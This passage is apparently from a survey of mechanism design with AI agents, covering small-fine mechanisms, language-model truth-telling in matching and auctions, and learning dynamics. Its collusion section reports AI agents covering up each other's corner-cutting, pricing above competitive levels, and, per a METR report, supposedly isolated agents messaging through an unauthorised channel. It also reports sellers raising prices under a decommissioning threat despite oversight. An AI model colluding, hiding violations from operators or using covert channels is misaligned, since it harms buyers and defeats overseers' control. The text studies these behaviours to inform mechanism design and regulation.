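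The prediction can also be inaccurate. In tests on randomly generated contract problems, the second network's predictions implied that the learned contracts raised the principal's payoff by 0.25 on average. When Thoma and colleagues calculated the equilibria with an exact solver, the average gain was only 0.05, and almost half the contracts left the principal worse off than no contract. For the looser kind of equilibrium, the predicted gain was 0.33 and the calculated gain was 0.20. The researchers suggest that the first network had learned to exploit the second network's errors. Fine-tuning each contract separately recovered much of the loss. Such a network could help propose mechanisms, but a designer who wants a guarantee still has to check the proposals by other means.

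### Small fines and long chains of reasoning

A mechanism that is easy to check may still require a lot of reasoning from the agents. In the best-known example, from 1992, Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima used iterated strict dominance to implement almost any goal with very small fines. Their theorem shows that, with three or more agents who know one another's preferences, the designer can get the outcome she wants with a probability as close to 1 as she likes.

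The mechanism splits each agent's report into K parts and randomly selects which part counts. A lie in one part can therefore gain an agent only 1/K of what a lie in the whole report would gain. The first agent to lie pays a fine. The designer detects lies by comparing each part with a separate preliminary report, for which agents receive a separate small reward for honesty.

A simplified version with two agents shows how the fine works. Suppose the agents know that a product is faulty, and the preliminary reports have established this. If both report that it is sound, each gets 120. If both report the fault, each gets 60, and if they disagree, each gets 20. If one agent lies, the other therefore gets 100 more by lying than by reporting the fault, so without fines it is an equilibrium for both to lie.

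The designer now splits the report into 101 parts, each worth 1/101 of these payoffs, and charges a fine of 1 to whichever agent lies first, or to both if they first lie in the same part. If the partner lies in part 1, an agent that tells the truth there loses 100/101 but avoids the fine. If the partner tells the truth in part 1, the agent gains 40/101 by telling the truth too. Lying in part 1 is therefore strictly dominated. Once both agents rule it out, part 2 is the first place where either could lie, and the same argument applies. After 101 rounds of elimination, the only strategy left for each agent is to tell the truth in every part.

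The number of parts must be greater than the gain from lying divided by the fine, so smaller fines require more parts and a longer chain of reasoning. The table shows the effect on two agents that can each reason only ten steps. Each agent starts by assuming that the other always lies, and each step makes it honest in one more part.

| Fine | Parts needed | Chance that a false report decides the outcome after ten steps |
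|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0% |
| 10 | 11 | 9% |
| 1 | 101 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | 99% |

Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal objected, also in 1992, that players might not follow such a chain of reasoning, using a coordination game as an example. In the example above, two agents that lie throughout get 119 each after the fine, while two honest agents get 60 each. Each step of the reasoning raises an agent's payoff by about 0.01, but when both agents follow every step, each ends up with 59 less. Players who both see this may prefer to keep lying. Abreu and Matsushima defended iterated strict dominance in reply, and expected the multiplying effect of the fines to work in practice. Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavaş tested the idea on people in 1996, in simple coordination games. More choices matched the equilibrium that the mechanism should have removed than the one it should have produced.

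More computing power would not fully answer the objection, because an agent that reasons perfectly may still lie if it doubts its partner. Suppose an agent can follow all 101 steps but is unsure whether its partner will be honest throughout or lie throughout. If it puts the chance that its partner lies throughout above about 29 percent, it does better to tell the truth in part 1 and lie in the rest.

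### What language models do in mechanisms

Experiments with language models give the most direct evidence on how AI agents play, and their results are encouraging for simple rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting for job seekers, students and parents in small matching markets. Each market had five agents on each side, and every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes a profitable lie easier to find. Hoshino and colleagues ran each combination of market, preferences and model 100 times, with GPT-5.2's extra reasoning switched off.

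They compared several procedures. In deferred acceptance, applicants apply in order of preference, and each school or employer provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. Truth-telling is a dominant strategy for the applicants. An efficiency-adjusted version reruns the procedure without certain applications that displaced someone else but were later rejected. This can give applicants better matches, though some of them may gain by lying. In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns choosing in a random order, so truth-telling is again dominant.

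| Procedure | Is truth-telling dominant? | Language models that told the truth | People who told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows are directly comparable, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the preferences and instructions from an earlier experiment on people. The last row is less comparable. The models told the truth more often than people in every case, but when truth-telling was no longer the dominant strategy, their rate fell while people's rose. Deferred acceptance also gave a stable result, in which no pair would rather leave their partners for each other, in at least 86 percent of runs in every setting. When the agents negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs, at most 60 percent of runs were stable in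 any setting.

But the models did not always tell the truth when doing so was dominant. In top trading cycles, where applicants in effect exchange their priorities, truth-telling is dominant, yet Gemini's rate of truth-telling was usually only 70 to 90 percent. It told the truth more often in the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where a lie could help. Truth-telling also varied with wording. Across all the procedures, the models reported truthfully in 58 percent of cases when the market was about jobs and 62 percent when it was about schools. Lapses of this kind allow the second-price auction's bad equilibrium to survive.

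Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found an even larger difference between models in a sealed-bid second-price auction. The bidder with the highest value, 90, should bid exactly 90. Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The errors did no harm because the next-highest value was only 65, so the right bidder still won every time. Against a rival who bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90. These are two small, older models from one developer, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But it shows that a market operator who checks only who wins could miss a change in bidding when an owner replaces one model with another.

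Unique implementation often requires agents to reason about one another, which a dominant-strategy rule does not. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tests this reasoning with games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one game, each player picks a number from 50 to 70 and receives that amount, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the other player's number. A player that does not think about the other picks 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on. In a new game for five players in a ring, the successive best replies begin 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, so a model cannot reach the right answer just by subtracting 3 each time.

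When Zhang and Sarkar told the models how deeply their opponents reasoned, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right move in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. The tests required up to ten levels of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 percent of trials, but it was within one level of the right answer in more than 90 percent. It usually calculated each best reply correctly but stopped one step too soon.

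The effect of such an error depends on the mechanism. In the 101-part report, an agent that stops reasoning one step short is dishonest in only one part. In a divide-and-conquer contract, each agent in the line has to reason one step further than the agent before it. If the fifth of ten agents stops one step short, it may shirk, and the five after it may then have too little incentive to work.

The models did much worse when they had to infer how an opponent reasoned from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves were fairly consistent, accuracy was about 80 to 90 percent in the number game, 55 to 66 percent in the ring, 10 to 18 percent in an auction where losers also pay, and under 3 percent in a bargaining game. When the opponent was not reasoning strategically at all, the models often reasoned several steps too far. Real markets are closer to this inference task, because nobody tells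 agents how deeply the others reason.

### Reasoning or remembering

Models may tell the truth at high rates because they work out that honesty is best, or because they recognize a famous mechanism and recall the textbook advice. Hoshino and colleagues omitted the mechanisms' names and any mention of dominant strategies from their instructions, but the models brought up both in their reasoning. The models also often lied, and benefited from it, under the Boston mechanism, an older school-choice procedure in which acceptances are immediately final. This shows that they did not simply tell the truth everywhere, but the Boston mechanism's weakness is also well known, so they may have recalled that too.

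*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models retrieve published solutions to standard games and have to compute solutions only for unfamiliar ones, where their limits show. Results from *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) support this. On random payoff tables without names or stories, models succeeded 34 percent of the time with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Giving the models solved examples lowered their success rate on the two-action tables to 10 percent.

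These figures are much lower than Zhang and Sarkar's, but the tasks were different. Zhang and Sarkar's models had a starting point and a set number of best replies to calculate, while the solution to a random table may require players to randomize. Training also helped, especially in games with a suitable structure. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* describes games with twelve actions per player that iterated dominance reduces to three. Models fine-tuned on solved games succeeded about 95 percent of the time, but they failed when the nine extra actions were random. This supports designing mechanisms that agents can solve by deleting dominated strategies.

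A designer can test whether a model is recalling a textbook answer by changing a familiar rule so that the answer is wrong. Suppose the winner of an auction pays the average of its own bid and the next-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 90 and faces a rival bid of 65 makes a profit of 12.5 by bidding 90, but 24.5 by bidding 66. A model that knows the rival's bid and still bids 90 is probably remembering the second-price auction. The designer should also test a new rule, with no published description, under which honesty is dominant. *GENSTRAT* (2026) describes a program that generates unfamiliar card games for testing many models. In more than 40,000 matches between 12 models, those that did more of the kinds of reasoning a game called for, such as planning ahead, tended to win by more.

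Remembered advice can still help with standard auctions and matching rules, as long as the advice is right. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of their mechanisms so that later models learn how to play them, but false explanations could reach models in the same way. No textbook will contain a contract with bonuses of 5.1 and 2.1 for one particular pair of agents, so those agents have to do the calculation.

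The designer could make that easier by giving the agents the argument along with the rules, so that each agent only has to check the argument's two steps. Even the 101-part report needs only one general argument, which an agent can check once and apply to every part. An agent that has checked the argument still has to judge whether its partner will act on it.

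## Collusion among agents

If two agents can make a deal, neither has to guess what the other will do. This helps the designer if they agree to do what she wants, but they may agree on something else. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but two agents might still gain by changing theirs together, even if the mechanism has only one equilibrium.

### A pact of silence

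Suppose two agents work for an operator, and each can gain 1 by cutting corners, for example by skipping a safety check. Only the other agent sees this, and it can send the operator proof. If it does, the offender loses 10 and the reporter gains 8.

Without a side contract, an agent that sees the other cut corners will report it, because reporting earns it 8 and staying silent earns it nothing. Cutting corners therefore brings an agent 1 − 10 = −9. Both agents can work this out, so compliance is the only subgame-perfect outcome, and the operator never has to pay a reward.

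Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, concluded that mechanisms with several stages, like this one, can implement almost any rule in economic settings, often with only two agents, and that three stages are enough. As in the example, the agents have to act separately.

Suppose the agents can sign an enforceable pact under which an agent that reports the other must pay it 9. An agent then loses 1 by reporting, so both agents cut corners and keep quiet, and each gains 1. If one owner runs both agents, the owner can tell them to keep quiet without a pact.

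Raising the reward to 12 does not help, because the agents can write a larger penalty into the pact. It also gives them a better scheme, in which one agent cuts corners on purpose and the other reports it. Together they pay 10 and receive 12, so each time they take 2 from the operator, plus the 1 the offender gains by cutting corners. The pair profits from staged offences at any reward above 9.

The operator could instead look for offences herself. If random audits catch more than one offence in ten, and the penalty is still 10, cutting corners is no longer worthwhile, even if both agents stay silent. But the audits must use evidence that the agents do not control.

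### What colluders know and can enforce

Strong equilibrium is the most demanding of several standards that theorists use to account for joint deviations. It requires that no group of agents can change their strategies together in a way that benefits every member. Maskin studied implementation under this standard in the 1970s. Compliance in the reporting example is not a strong equilibrium, because both agents gain if they both cut corners and keep quiet.

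Strong equilibrium assumes that colluders know one another's preferences and will stick to a joint plan even when one of them could gain by breaking it. In 1987 Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a weaker standard, coalition-proof equilibrium, which needs to withstand only joint plans that no member or smaller group would want to break. Compliance meets this standard because either agent would break an unenforced pact of silence to earn 8. The right standard for a market therefore depends on whether its agents can enforce pacts.

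Joint deviations can also help the designer. With bonuses of 2.1 each, the two-agent contract has a bad Nash equilibrium in which both agents shirk. But agents that can change strategies together would both start working, which raises each one's payoff from 0.42 to 0.89. Both working is then the only strong equilibrium, and the principal expects to pay 3.78, compared with 6.48 at bonuses of 5.1 and 2.1.

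*Robust Coalitional Implementation* (Guo and Yannelis, 2020) studies how collusion affects a designer who does not know what the agents believe. If she also does not know which coalitions can form, she can fully implement only goals that meet strict conditions. If she has some information about the possible coalitions, allowing for joint manipulation may help her.

Colluding agents may also not know each other's private information. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed a framework for this case, in which the agents can sign a binding side contract. The agents then face much the same problem as the designer, because they have to give each other a reason to tell the truth. In the settings Laffont and Martimort studied, the designer could prevent collusion without any loss if the agents' private information was independent, but not if it was correlated.

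*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) extended this work and gave a simple example. A buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder wins and receives the other's bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. But if the suppliers agree beforehand which of them will win, the other bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

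In Che and Kim's alternative, the buyer always pays 2/3 to the higher bidder, who then pays the lower bidder the amount of the lower bid to do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The cheaper supplier does the job and earns 0.3, while the other keeps about 0.07. The buyer pays 2/3 however the suppliers bid, and the cheaper one already does the job, so they have nothing to gain by colluding.

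Che and Kim call this "selling the firm" to the agents. They prove that in many settings with risk-neutral agents, the principal can do as well with collusion as without it. When the agents' information is correlated, the method needs more than two agents. It can also prevent collusion by part of a group if the principal can identify at least two of the colluders and some further conditions hold.

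The protection depends on when the agents collude. Che and Kim assume they do so only after accepting the buyer's terms. If suppliers could share their costs before accepting, they would refuse the job whenever both costs were above 2/3, which happens one time in nine. The protection also requires suppliers that can bear losses. If their costs are 0.8 and 0.9, the lower-cost supplier loses about 0.03 and the other loses 0.1.

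A single participant can also pose as several. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied such false-name bids in a 2004 paper. Suppose two bidders in a generalized Vickrey auction each want two items only as a pair. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 8. If both bid truthfully, bidder 1 wins and pays 8. But bidder 2 can enter under two names, each offering 11 for a different item. Each name pays only for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. That loss is zero because either name alone would still beat bidder 1, so bidder 2 gets both items for free.

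In the generalized Vickrey auction, truth-telling is a dominant strategy for any bidder limited to one name. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for several items can always choose the best allocation, let bidders stay out, and prevent them from gaining by using false names. The generalized Vickrey auction does prevent such gains in some cases, such as when the units are identical and each extra unit is worth less to a buyer than the one before.

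| Approach | What colluders know about one another | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Strong equilibrium | Each other's preferences | Any joint plan that benefits every member |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium | Each other's preferences | Nothing, so the plan must hold without enforcement |
| Che and Kim's mechanisms | Not each other's private information | Any side contract that all members sign after joining the mechanism |
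| False-name bids | Everything, because one party controls all the names | Everything |

### Repeated play as a substitute for a contract

Agents that meet repeatedly may not need a contract to collude. Suppose both agents in the reporting example cut corners and keep quiet in every round, but if either reports, both will comply in every later round. Let δ be the chance that each round is followed by another. An agent that reports gets 8 immediately but gives up future gains worth δ/(1 − δ) on average. Silence is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least 8/9.

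With a reward of 12, collusion requires less patience. Each agent can cut corners and report the other in every round, which gives each of them 1 − 10 + 12 = 3 per round. An agent that reported without cutting corners would get 12 once and nothing afterwards. Continuing to collude is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is at least 12 if δ is at least 3/4.

These are examples of the folk theorem in game theory. If agents are patient enough and can see what the others did, repeated play can sustain almost any outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself. Compliance in every round is still an equilibrium but no longer the only one, so a proof of uniqueness for a single round does not cover the repeated game.

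Even the two-agent contract with bonuses of 5.1 and 2.1 no longer guarantees that working is the only equilibrium if the principal offers it in every round. The agents could both shirk for 99 rounds and work in the hundredth, restarting the count if either deviated. Agent 1 averages about 1.046 by following this pattern and would get 1.04 by working in every round while agent 2 shirked, so it follows the pattern if it is patient enough. Both agents would earn more by always working, so they have little reason to settle on this equilibrium, but the contract no longer rules it out. In the reporting example, however, the agents would prefer the new equilibrium.

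A fixed last round can restore the guarantee in theory. If a single round has only one equilibrium, agents that know which round is last will play that equilibrium in it. They then have no reason to play anything else in the round before, and so on back to the first. But with 200 rounds, this reasoning takes 200 steps, and agents may abandon it for the same reasons as in the 101-part report.

### What is different about AI agents

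The theory of side contracts relies partly on colluders not knowing each other's private information. Copies of one model might share their records, or predict each other by asking what they would do themselves. They may also settle on the same plan without exchanging a message. Che and Kim's fixed price would still protect the buyer from such agents if the agents had already accepted her terms. A mechanism that relied on agents' secrets from each other to prevent collusion would no longer work.

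Agents can also communicate easily, and their communication is hard to confine. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in a test had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel.

Agents that can read each other's code could enforce a pact without a court, as in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. In the reporting example, each agent would cut corners and keep quiet only if the other's code was identical to its own. Contracts like those that Haupt and colleagues gave their learning agents could also enforce such a pact.

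Sellers could also collude through a supplier without making a pact themselves. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a vendor might sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high together. Each firm could simply buy the agent that earned the most.

### Evidence from pricing experiments

The best-known early evidence is a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which two sellers of similar products set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish a price cut for a while and then return to high prices, much as in the repeated reporting game.

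That training took a long time. Later researchers disputed what caused the high prices. Hadfield and Koh describe work suggesting that the programs had explored too little, since making them explore more lowered prices. A program that has rarely tried low prices may avoid them even if it has not learned that they lead to punishment.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the same kind of market. The instructions told each agent to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents saw past prices but could not exchange messages. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions.

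The wording affected how far prices rose. A text that repeated the aim of maximizing profit led to total profits close to a monopolist's, while one mentioning that undercutting usually brings more sales led to lower prices. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times and found similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

They also tested whether fear of a price war was part of the cause. They returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its prices again. The agent set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the agents' explanations alone, because it shows that changing the plan changes the price.

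A market used in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) illustrates how repeated play can sustain a higher price than a single round. Four firms with a unit cost of 1 sell similar products. In a single round, the equilibrium price is 1.33 and each firm earns about 0.08. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20. Under Lee's demand formula, a firm that undercuts the others does best by charging about 1.6, which earns it about 0.35 for one round. If everyone then returned to 1.33, the firm would earn 0.12 less in every later round than it did at the high price. The high price is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game if the chance of another round is above about 56 percent.

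Lee tested this market with low-cost models from four developers, set to do little or no extended reasoning. He ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. Four Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made, four Gemini agents 72 percent and four DeepSeek agents 24 percent. Four GPT agents captured none of it, but their prices drifted above the monopoly level, so buyers did not benefit.

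Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion either. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of their component models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one agent from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Among the three models that colluded, Gemini set the highest prices but earned the least, because its rivals charged slightly less. A regulator that punished the agent leading prices upward could therefore miss the agents that profited most.

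### When agents fail to collude

Other experiments show how easily collusion can weaken. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They varied how far ahead the agents were instructed to look and what data the agents could see, and they paired some agents with other kinds of pricing program.

| Sellers in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
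|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model than the other | 21% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results mostly fit the theory of repeated play. An impatient agent has more to gain from a price cut, and an agent that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot tell when to punish them. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. But Lee's four-seller markets were sometimes highly collusive, so adding sellers does not reliably prevent collusion with every model.

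Collusion may depend more on what the agents see than on who makes them. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one gets all the customers. They first tested seven standard learning algorithms, pairing each with itself and with every other one. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive level.

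In the same market, language models could sustain high prices when they saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round. When they saw only summaries of their own results and chose a range of prices every 25 rounds, prices fell close to cost. In separate tests with similar but not identical goods, hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history had the largest effects. Each of those tests had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

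When agents had full histories and could see rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of their written plans discussed the opponent, compared with only 3 to 6 percent when they had summaries and could not see rival prices.

A language model can also raise prices with a partner that cannot plan to collude. Bichler and colleagues paired one with a rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round, the model matched the rule's price exactly. Because they split the customers, the rule made a sale every round and kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum by round 21. This was a single run, but it shows why banning agreements may not be enough to prevent high prices.

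### Messages, bans and sanctions

Agents that can talk to one another can reach agreements more easily, but talking doesn't make those agreements binding. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five buyers and five sellers, all language models, trade for 30 rounds. Each unit was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. Sellers that could message one another coordinated more and asked for higher prices. The average trade price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without.

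But the sellers earned less in total with messages than without them, about 451 compared with 613, probably because higher asking prices cost them sales. With only ten sessions of each kind, the difference could be chance. So neither an attempt to collude nor a high asking price proves that collusion raises sellers' earnings.

Monitoring lowered the sellers' prices, but it made little difference once they were under pressure. When Agrawal and colleagues told the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their licences, the average price fell to 86.24. When the chief executive also sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average rose to 96.16. It was almost the same when sellers received the threat but had no overseer.

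None of these experiments gave the agents a side contract that a third party would enforce. They test repeated play and unenforced promises, and may understate how much agents could collude with enforceable contracts. Lee notes that competition law generally requires an agreement, and agents that merely respond to each other's prices may never make one.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban with enforced sanctions. Pairs of language models chose how much of two goods to produce. Some pairs had no rule, some had a ban in their instructions, and some faced an automatic system of warnings, fines and suspensions based on public market data. Such a system can deter collusion if

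p × S ≥ the gain from colluding

where p is the chance that it detects the collusion and S is the expected cost of the sanctions that follow. The audits in the reporting example work in the same way, with S at 10 and the gain at 1.

Each condition had 90 runs. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of the runs with no rule and 5.6 percent of the runs with sanctions. The written ban made no reliable difference. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion, so the effect of such instructions seems to depend on the model and the market.

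Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their own system. Its sanctions and their measure of success both focused on whether the firms divided the market by specializing in different goods. If both firms cut production of both goods by the same percentage from the competitive level, they could raise prices without specializing further, and the measure would show no collusion.

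## Changing populations of learning agents

A unique equilibrium is the only outcome in which no agent has a reason to change what it does, but uniqueness does not guarantee that agents starting elsewhere will reach it. Many agents learn by adjusting to results or to one another, and in an open market owners keep adding, updating and withdrawing them. A designer therefore needs to know whether the agents will reach the equilibrium before the population changes again.

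### Learners that miss a unique equilibrium

An adjustment rule is "uncoupled" if each agent responds to its own payoffs and the others' actions, but not to the others' payoffs. Most learning programs are uncoupled, because an agent can usually observe others' actions more easily than their payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

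In one example, three agents each choose left or right. Agent 1 earns 1 if its choice differs from agent 2's, agent 2 earns 1 if its choice differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 earns 1 if its choice differs from agent 1's. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses left half the time.

Suppose agent 1 instead chooses left 51 percent of the time, while the others stay at 50 percent. These frequencies are the equilibrium of a slightly different game, where only agent 3's payoffs have changed, so a rule that always finds equilibrium must keep agent 1 at 51 percent in that game. But agent 1 doesn't know agent 3's payoffs, so it can't tell the two games apart and stays at 51 percent in the original game too. The same argument applies to the other agents, so no agent corrects its own small deviation. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the equilibrium is then unstable.

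The theorem still allows some positive results. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules do converge in special families of games, including games solvable by iterated dominance. Other uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibrium, in which agents may follow private recommendations. Hart and Mas-Colell also showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach an equilibrium in which no agent randomizes, if the game has one. But such rules work by searching, which may take a long time in a large game.

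### What dominance adds

The two-agent contract belongs to a family of games for which a much stronger result holds. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) studies games in which each agent gains more from raising its action when the others raise theirs. The contract fits this description because an agent's work adds 0.2 to the chance of success if its partner shirks and 0.5 if its partner works.

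Milgrom and Roberts's theorem covers any agents that eventually stop choosing actions that the others' recent play does not justify. An action is justified unless some other action would have done better against everything in the range of that play. Bayesian learners meet this weak requirement, as do agents that simply play the best reply to the previous round. The theorem shows that the actions of such agents end up between the lowest and the highest Nash equilibrium, which are also the lowest and highest actions that survive iterated dominance.

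With bonuses of 2.1 each, those limits are "both shirk" and "both work", so the theorem doesn't narrow down what the agents will do. With bonuses of 5.1 and 2.1, both limits are "both work", so the agents end up working whatever they do at first. Milgrom and Roberts also cite a proof by Faruk Gul that, in finite games generally, a large class of learners ends up with strategies that rational agents could play.

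Learning can therefore replace some of the reasoning that agents find difficult. Suppose two agents lie in every part of their first 101-part reports, and then always give the best reply to each other's last report. They become honest in one more part each round, and are fully honest after 101 rounds. But each step raises an agent's payoff by only about 0.01, which the agent could easily miss if its payoff also varies for other reasons.

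Convergence can also be slow. Suppose agent 1 shirks for 100 rounds and then always works, while agent 2 gives the best reply to agent 1's average behaviour so far. At a bonus of 2.1, agent 2 starts working only after another 1,160 rounds, when agent 1 has worked in more than 92 percent of all rounds. At a bonus of 2.5, agent 2 would start after only 200. If agent 2 considered only the last 20 rounds, it would adjust sooner, but at a bonus of 2.1 it would shirk again if agent 1 shirked in two of them.

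The guarantee is weaker for mechanisms that rely on weak dominance. *Adaptive Learning and Iterated Weak Dominance* (Marx, 1999) connects learning to iterated weak dominance only when the learning process converges.

Agents that adjust their behavior over time do not always abandon even a strictly dominated strategy. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm constructed games in which such a strategy survives indefinitely under many standard models of evolving populations, because the population keeps cycling and the strategy often does well enough for some agents to adopt it. This cannot happen when agents choose between only two actions, as in the contract, because the dominant action always earns more.

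### Mechanisms built for learners

A designer can also choose rules that make learning easier. In 2002, Sandholm studied a road planner who does not know what drivers want but charges each driver for the delay they cause others at the current level of traffic. He showed that traffic then settles into efficient use of the roads from any starting point, under a broad class of rules for how drivers adjust their choices.

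The same idea works for software. Suppose many agents choose between two servers. The delay on server A is 10 minutes multiplied by the share of agents using it, and the delay on server B is always 10 minutes. Without a charge, everyone drifts to A and waits 10 minutes. If half used each server, the average wait would be 7.5 minutes. Each agent on A adds a total of 10 minutes multiplied by A's share to the other agents' delays, so the operator charges agents on A the equivalent of that added delay. A's delay plus the charge is then less than B's delay when under half the agents use A, and more when over half do. Agents that move towards the server with the lower total therefore settle at an even split. When new agents arrive, the operator only has to update the charge.

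This works because agents on a crowded server want to avoid one another. In the two-agent contract, an agent wants to work when its partner does, so both good and bad outcomes can be stable. Sandholm extended his approach to such cases in 2007. If agents choose with a certain kind of randomness, his prices lead them to behave efficiently most of the time in the long run, though they may first spend a long time in a bad state.

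Ranking rules can affect stability in a similar way. *Towards Socially-Beneficial Multi-Agent Systems* (Madmon, 2026) summarizes work on creators who compete for attention on a search or recommendation platform. If the platform always gives the top place to the most relevant item, creators may keep changing their content indefinitely. Madmon and his co-authors designed another ranking rule under which, if each change benefits the creator who makes it, the changes must eventually end.

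In 2011, Antonio Cabrales and Roberto Serrano took a more general approach, asking which goals a designer can implement when agents switch to replies that improve their payoffs. They found that the answer depends on a condition close to Maskin's. In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) note that this approach requires agents to choose every improving reply with positive probability. Agents that always ignore certain improvements could remain stuck.

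Banerjee and colleagues chose correlated equilibrium because some simple learning rules are known to lead to it. They proved that a designer can make the desired outcome the only one possible in correlated equilibrium if and only if her goal meets Maskin's condition. The result requires that the agents all know one another's preferences and that the designer can charge fines larger than anything an agent could gain by changing the outcome, though nobody pays these fines in equilibrium.

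In their example, a buyer values an item at 12 or 20, and the seller's cost is 2 or 8. The price should be 6 if both are low and 10 otherwise. Suppose the seller's cost is 8, but the buyer reports 12 and the seller reports 2. The seller would lose 2 at a price of 6. The mechanism lets the seller request to sell half the quantity for 3 instead, which reduces its loss to 1. A seller whose cost was really 2 would earn 4 from the full sale and only 2 from the half sale, so it would not make this request when its report was true.

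In simulations of the case with a value of 12 and a cost of 8, learning agents settled on the truth after about 200 rounds. Under two older mechanisms, they needed about 2,500 and 5,000 rounds.

But the theorem does not fully cover the learning rule that Banerjee and colleagues describe. Under that rule, an agent has no regret overall, meaning that its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. To ensure correlated equilibrium, an agent must also have no regret about each message separately, meaning that it would not have done better on average by sending some other message every time it sent that one. The simulations are therefore encouraging evidence about one small market, but they do not demonstrate the theorem.

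### Turnover in the two-agent contract

The learning results assume that the same agents keep adjusting to one another. Suppose instead that agent 2 meets a new agent 1 in each round, and that a share q of these partners always shirk because they do not respond to bonuses. They might be running outdated instructions, for example. The rest work, because agent 1's bonus is 5.1. If agent 2 cannot tell its partners apart, it works for a bonus of b if

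b × [0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q] ≥ 1

At a bonus of 2, this holds only if q is zero, so agent 2 must be certain that its partner will work. At a bonus of 2.5, the bracket must be at least 0.4, so agent 2 still works if up to one third of its possible partners are unresponsive.

| Agent 2's bonus | Largest share of unresponsive partners | Expected bill if both agents work | Success rate just below that share | Success rate just above it |
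|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 8% | 6.48 | 86% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 33% | 6.84 | 73% | 33% |
| 3 | 56% | 7.29 | 62% | 29% |
| 4 | 83% | 8.19 | 48% | 23% |
| 5 | 100% | 9.09 | 40% | No drop |

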